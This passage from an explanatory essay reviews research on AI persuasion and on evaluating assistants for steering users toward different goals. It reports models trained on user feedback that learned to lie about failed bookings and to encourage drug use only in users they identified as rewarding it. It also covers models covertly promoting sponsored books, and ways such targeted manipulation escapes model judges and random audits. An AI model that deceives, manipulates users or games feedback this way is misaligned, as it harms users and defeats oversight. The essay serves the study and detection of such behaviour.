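| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |

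Personalisation added only about a twentieth of the 8.34 points by which a basic prompt moved opinions. The methods that added most also made the models' claims less accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) similarly traced much of AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, but only tied with them after the debaters had received coaching and the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

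Smaller studies of personalised messages conflict. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so personalising on a wrong inference can be worse than not personalising. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that personalised climate stories had no significant effect on donations or support for climate policy, compared with a factual report.

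*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings may differ because researchers personalise in different ways. An assistant might also learn much more about someone from months of requests than their age and party. But long use has effects apart from what the assistant learns. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them.

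### Steering people who asked for help

Most of these experiments concern opinions that participants had not asked anyone to change. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied people who wanted help with a choice, which is closer to an assistant's work. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models of the time. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing freely would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

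Afterwards, participants could say whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
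| Chat, model told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with the model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format itself made little difference, and labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of promotion. The models rarely made things up. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was also associated with sponsored choices, but the experiment didn't control when the models did this, so it doesn't show how much tailoring contributed. The stakes were also low, and someone choosing a doctor or a pension might be harder to steer.

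Covert persuasion on a subject the user hasn't raised seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's known view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

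The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the lack of opportunities doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered more of them received more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. The covert group was also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

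A shopper asks for recommendations, so every reply can steer the choice, and many readers have no strong preference between two good novels. The voters, by contrast, already had a view and were usually talking about something else. An assistant may therefore have the most influence over what the user is currently asking for, particularly where the user hasn't settled the details.

### When the user's goal can change

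In an assistance game, θ stands for a goal that the person has and the machine tries to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change over time and let the machine's actions change it. The same action can then have different values to the same person at different times, so a developer has to decide whose evaluation counts:

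value at the time = Σ R(action at step t, judged by θ at step t)

value by first wishes = Σ R(action at step t, judged by θ at the start)

value by last wishes = Σ R(action at step t, judged by θ at the end)

R is the reward, and each sum runs over all the steps. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would score the first exposure −100, but it changes him so that he scores each later one +100. If each exposure is scored by what Bob wants at the time, the first two cancel out and a third makes the total positive, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead should convert him. If every exposure is scored by what he wants at the end, even one gives a positive total.

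Judging by Bob's first wishes protects him here, but it would work badly if he began as a conspiracy theorist. The system would then try to keep him one, even if he later rejected the theories. Acting on someone's first wishes can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served this ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

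Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find fault with all of them. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI system. In Bob's case, this means the system can't do anything. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent bad influence either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

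The report request shows how this affects a score. Suppose 100 users want a rewrite, and an assistant that attempts one satisfies 50 of them. The assistant could instead persuade users that they only need the typos fixed. Assume that everyone it tries to persuade agrees and that 90% of them are satisfied, although proofreading never meets their original goal.

| What the assistant does | Score if goals are recorded before | Score if goals are recorded after |
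|---|---|---|
| Attempts a rewrite for everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Steers 10 users, chosen at random | 45 | 54 |
| Steers everyone | 0 | 90 |
| Steers only the 50 whose rewrites would fail | 50 | 95 |

If goals are recorded afterwards, steering users at random adds 4 points to the score for every ten users steered, although 5 fewer people get what they came for. The policy in the last row is the best on either measure, but it requires the assistant to predict which users it will disappoint. That policy could be honest, with the assistant admitting that it can't do a good rewrite and offering to proofread instead, but the scores would be the same if it told those users that their prose was already perfect.

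*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the gradual version of this "preference laundering". Over a long period, a system's own objectives become part of what its users want, and the system then appears to be serving those users.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model can learn to manipulate without being told to. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small and now long outdated model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when told of the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of going.

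In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

Paid raters are harder to target individually than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response. A user's messages contain a good deal of information about the user, so a model that is better at inferring things about users can target them more easily.

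Adding safety examples did little to correct the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying but more often nudged users to reconsider the trip.

Williams and colleagues chose simulated users who would reward bad behaviour, so their experiment shows what training can produce, not how often it happens. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a milder failure of this kind with real users. In later experiments, researchers gave models a hidden goal. *CogManip* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, when told to push users towards a particular outcome, tended to choose emotional tactics that weakened users' resistance. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study in which models with a hidden goal steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, though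 the models had no instructions about tactics. These results show that models can find manipulative methods without being taught them, but not that ordinary training gives models such a goal.

### Which reference answers resist steering

The time at which an evaluator fixes the reference answer matters more here than who supplies it. An assistant can't raise its score by changing a user's mind if the reference answer is a label for the first message, or the user's own account, given before the reply, of what they wanted. But such a test covers only how the assistant interpreted the request, so it can't detect steering later in the conversation.

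Outside raters could look for steering by reading whole conversations. The assistant isn't trying to persuade them, but subtle influence may still look like good advice. Williams and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it detected open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed the nudges in the booking conversations. Counting suspicious tactics isn't enough either. In the study of 10,101 people by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was given a hidden goal and argued for one side of a question. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than one-sided information cards did, and the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effect.

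Reading a random sample of conversations can easily miss targeted manipulation. If an assistant manipulates 2% of users, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing no manipulation (0.98⁵⁰). Comparing conversations works better. One warm recommendation of a novel looks harmless, but thousands of chats would show that the assistant recommends sponsored novels more warmly. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could likewise send the same prompts repeatedly and watch for politicised changes in the answers.

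Users can't reliably report steering they didn't notice, and they may endorse the result. In the book experiment, participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. About a third kept the book, and the share was no lower among those the model had persuaded. After the researchers explained what had happened, the share fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have found a book they would enjoy, but their approval is little evidence of whether the assistant was trying to serve them, since the sponsored books were chosen at random.

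The quality of an outcome check depends on the goal it uses. A program can confirm that the typos are gone, but not that the user wanted proofreading. Tests that assign a goal to a simulated user avoid this problem, because the simulated user can keep that goal whatever the assistant says. But an assistant that would talk real people out of their goals can look harmless in such a test.

### Recording goals and checking back

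An evaluator can ask users for their goal before the conversation and again at the end, then score the assistant against each answer. In the example, an assistant that steers everyone scores 0 against the first answer and 90 against the second, and a gap that large is worth investigating. But a user might have a good reason to change their mind, such as learning that the report is due tonight. So the evaluator should also record who suggested the new goal and what reasons they gave, then check whether those reasons were true and whether they left out anything important.

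Some users would change their minds even without an assistant. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's wants would have developed without the system, and an evaluator can estimate this by randomly assigning some users to work without the assistant. If 10 in 100 unassisted users give up on a rewrite, compared with 60 in 100 who had the assistant, the assistant probably accounts for about 50 of those 60 changes. This works even if no user notices the influence, though detecting small effects requires large groups. The comparison doesn't show whether the influence was good, since a good tutor also changes what students want.

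A follow-up can show whether a change lasted. In one of the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. But how long a change lasts doesn't show whether it came from manipulation, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and a successful manipulation may last. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for fast food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health makes her happier than encouraging her to eat well, and in the end she is truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet. An evaluator who asked her a month later whether she was happy with the assistant would find nothing wrong. The evaluator would also have to ask about her health and compare it with that of people who started with the same goal but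 no assistant.
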